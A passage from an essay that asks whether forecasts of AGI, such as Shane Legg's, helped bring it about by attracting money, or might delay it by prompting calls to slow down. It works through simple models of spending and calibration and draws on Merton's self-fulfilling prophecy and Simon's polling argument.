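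DeepMind also prompted the founding of a competitor, OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk and Altman launched OpenAI that December. This is probably the strongest link between Legg's forecast and the present AI boom, since Legg co-founded DeepMind and OpenAI released ChatGPT. The link has several steps, though, and Google would have had a large AI programme without DeepMind.

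A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much the extra money could have sped up AGI. Suppose AGI needs a fixed amount of computing, and the forecasts led people to spend f times as much at every date as they otherwise would have. If the available computing doubles every T years, the extra money brings AGI forward by T × log₂f years. T is about 1.5 years if spending stays flat and computers only get cheaper. For the largest AI models since 2010, T has been roughly half a year, because companies have also spent more every year.

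| Spending compared with a world without the forecasts | Time gained if computing doubles every 18 months | Time gained if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 10 times | 5 years | 20 months |
| 100 times | 10 years | 3.3 years |

When spending on AI is growing fast, extra money brings AGI forward by less time, because a world that spent less would soon reach the same level. Even if the forecasts were responsible for nine-tenths of all spending on AI, far more than the evidence supports, they would bring AGI forward by less than two years at the recent rate of growth. That is too little to explain why AGI now looks possible around 2028 rather than in 2085, the median date scientists gave in the 2000s.

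The calculation leaves out the effect of attracting talented people and new ideas. It also assumes that enough computing power produces AGI, an assumption Yudkowsky and others reject.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, whose median date for a 50% chance of passing the Turing test was 2040. When the organisers asked them to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, they moved their dates by only a few years. The result is hard to interpret because some of them saw $1 billion instead, due to a typo, but the small change is about what one would expect from the table.

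### Near dates and calls to slow down

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In a footnote, Merton calls this the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails. If enough people believe AGI will arrive in 2028 and fear it, they may delay it.

People worried about this when the sums were still small. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a forum post, responds to a $15 million investment in the AI start-up Vicarious by a group that included Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. In one of the post's worst cases, the deal leads to $450 million of similar projects over ten years, which would pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic research on making AI more capable. Alphabet's 2026 budget averages more than $450 million a day.

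The most prominent call to slow down came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the industry to slow, but not pause, the release of frontier models. Legg told the *Financial Times* a few days later that the idea was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", CNA reports. In the same interview he repeated his 50% forecast, which such a slowdown would make less likely to come true.

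Legg was launching the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, which he directs with Hassabis and Google's James Manyika. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's opening essay says the remaining gaps in AI systems should close soon and lists loss of control over self-improving systems as a risk. These worries come from what AI systems can already do. CNA likewise connects the companies' warnings to reports that AI agents now write software and help to build other AI systems. The old forecasts don't seem to have prompted the calls to slow down or attracted most of the money.

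A slowdown could easily determine whether a forecast is right. In late November Legg put the chance of AGI before 2028 at about 65%, with thirteen months to go. If the chance was the same in each month, a pause that removed three of the thirteen months would lower his 65% to about 55%, and one that removed six would lower it to about 43%.

He presumably didn't expect one, since he raised his probability ten weeks after Amodei's call. Google didn't act as if it expected one either. In the months leading up to the end of November it released four new versions of its Gemini models, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called being at the frontier "priority zero".

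Alarm about AI can also speed up its development. Altman told Musk in an email that he doubted anyone could stop AI, and their exchange led to the founding of OpenAI, another laboratory trying to build it.

### How much credit an influential forecaster deserves

Merton warned that people who make self-fulfilling prophecies will cite what happened as proof that they were right. A villager might predict, for example, that the hall will have a new roof by June. If she has read the builder's schedule, a new roof in June shows that she was well informed, but if the neighbours gave money because she sounded so sure, it shows that she was persuasive. Both kinds of success are useful, but only the first is a reason to listen to her next prediction, about a hall in another village.

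Calibration doesn't distinguish between them. Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces, and g(p) the true probability once people have heard it and reacted. Her forecast is accurate if p = g(p). Suppose the chance of AGI by 2028 would be 45% if nobody made a forecast, and that each ten points she announces adds one point:

g(p) = 45% + 0.1p

The accurate forecast is then 50%, and five of those points come from her own influence. Now suppose that the chance would be 60% without a forecast, and that alarm takes away two points for every ten she announces:

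g(p) = 60% − 0.2p

The accurate forecast is again 50%. She would get the same logarithmic score either way, and nobody could tell from her record whether she had sped AGI up or slowed it down.

In 1954 Herbert Simon used this reasoning to show that pollsters can in principle publish an accurate election forecast even when it changes how people vote. If g has no sudden jumps, at least one forecast p must satisfy p = g(p). Merton's bank has two such values, because it survives if nobody expects it to fail and fails if everybody does. A depositor who spreads a rumour that the bank will fail can therefore be right without knowing anything about its accounts, if the rumour causes the failure.

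Belief can't produce a machine that nobody knows how to build, so AGI is not much like the bank. Influence can move the date only as far as the technology allows. Simon and Minsky were leaders of their field with government money behind them, in a far better position to make their forecasts come true than Legg was in 2009, but their forecasts still failed.

If the forecasts sped up AI progress, that helped some of them more than others. Legg gives a probability that AGI arrives by a deadline, and Kurzweil's bet has a deadline too, so faster progress makes both more likely to be right. Vinge never ran a laboratory or raised money for one, so he probably did the least of the three to bring about what he predicted. His influence came mostly through an idea that was not tied to a particular year.

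If Google DeepMind builds minimal AGI in 2028, Legg will deserve credit more for helping to build it than for predicting it, and he will bear more of the responsibility for what follows. If another company builds it first, his prediction will deserve more credit. Even then, he may have had some influence, since OpenAI was founded partly because Google owned DeepMind, which he co-founded.
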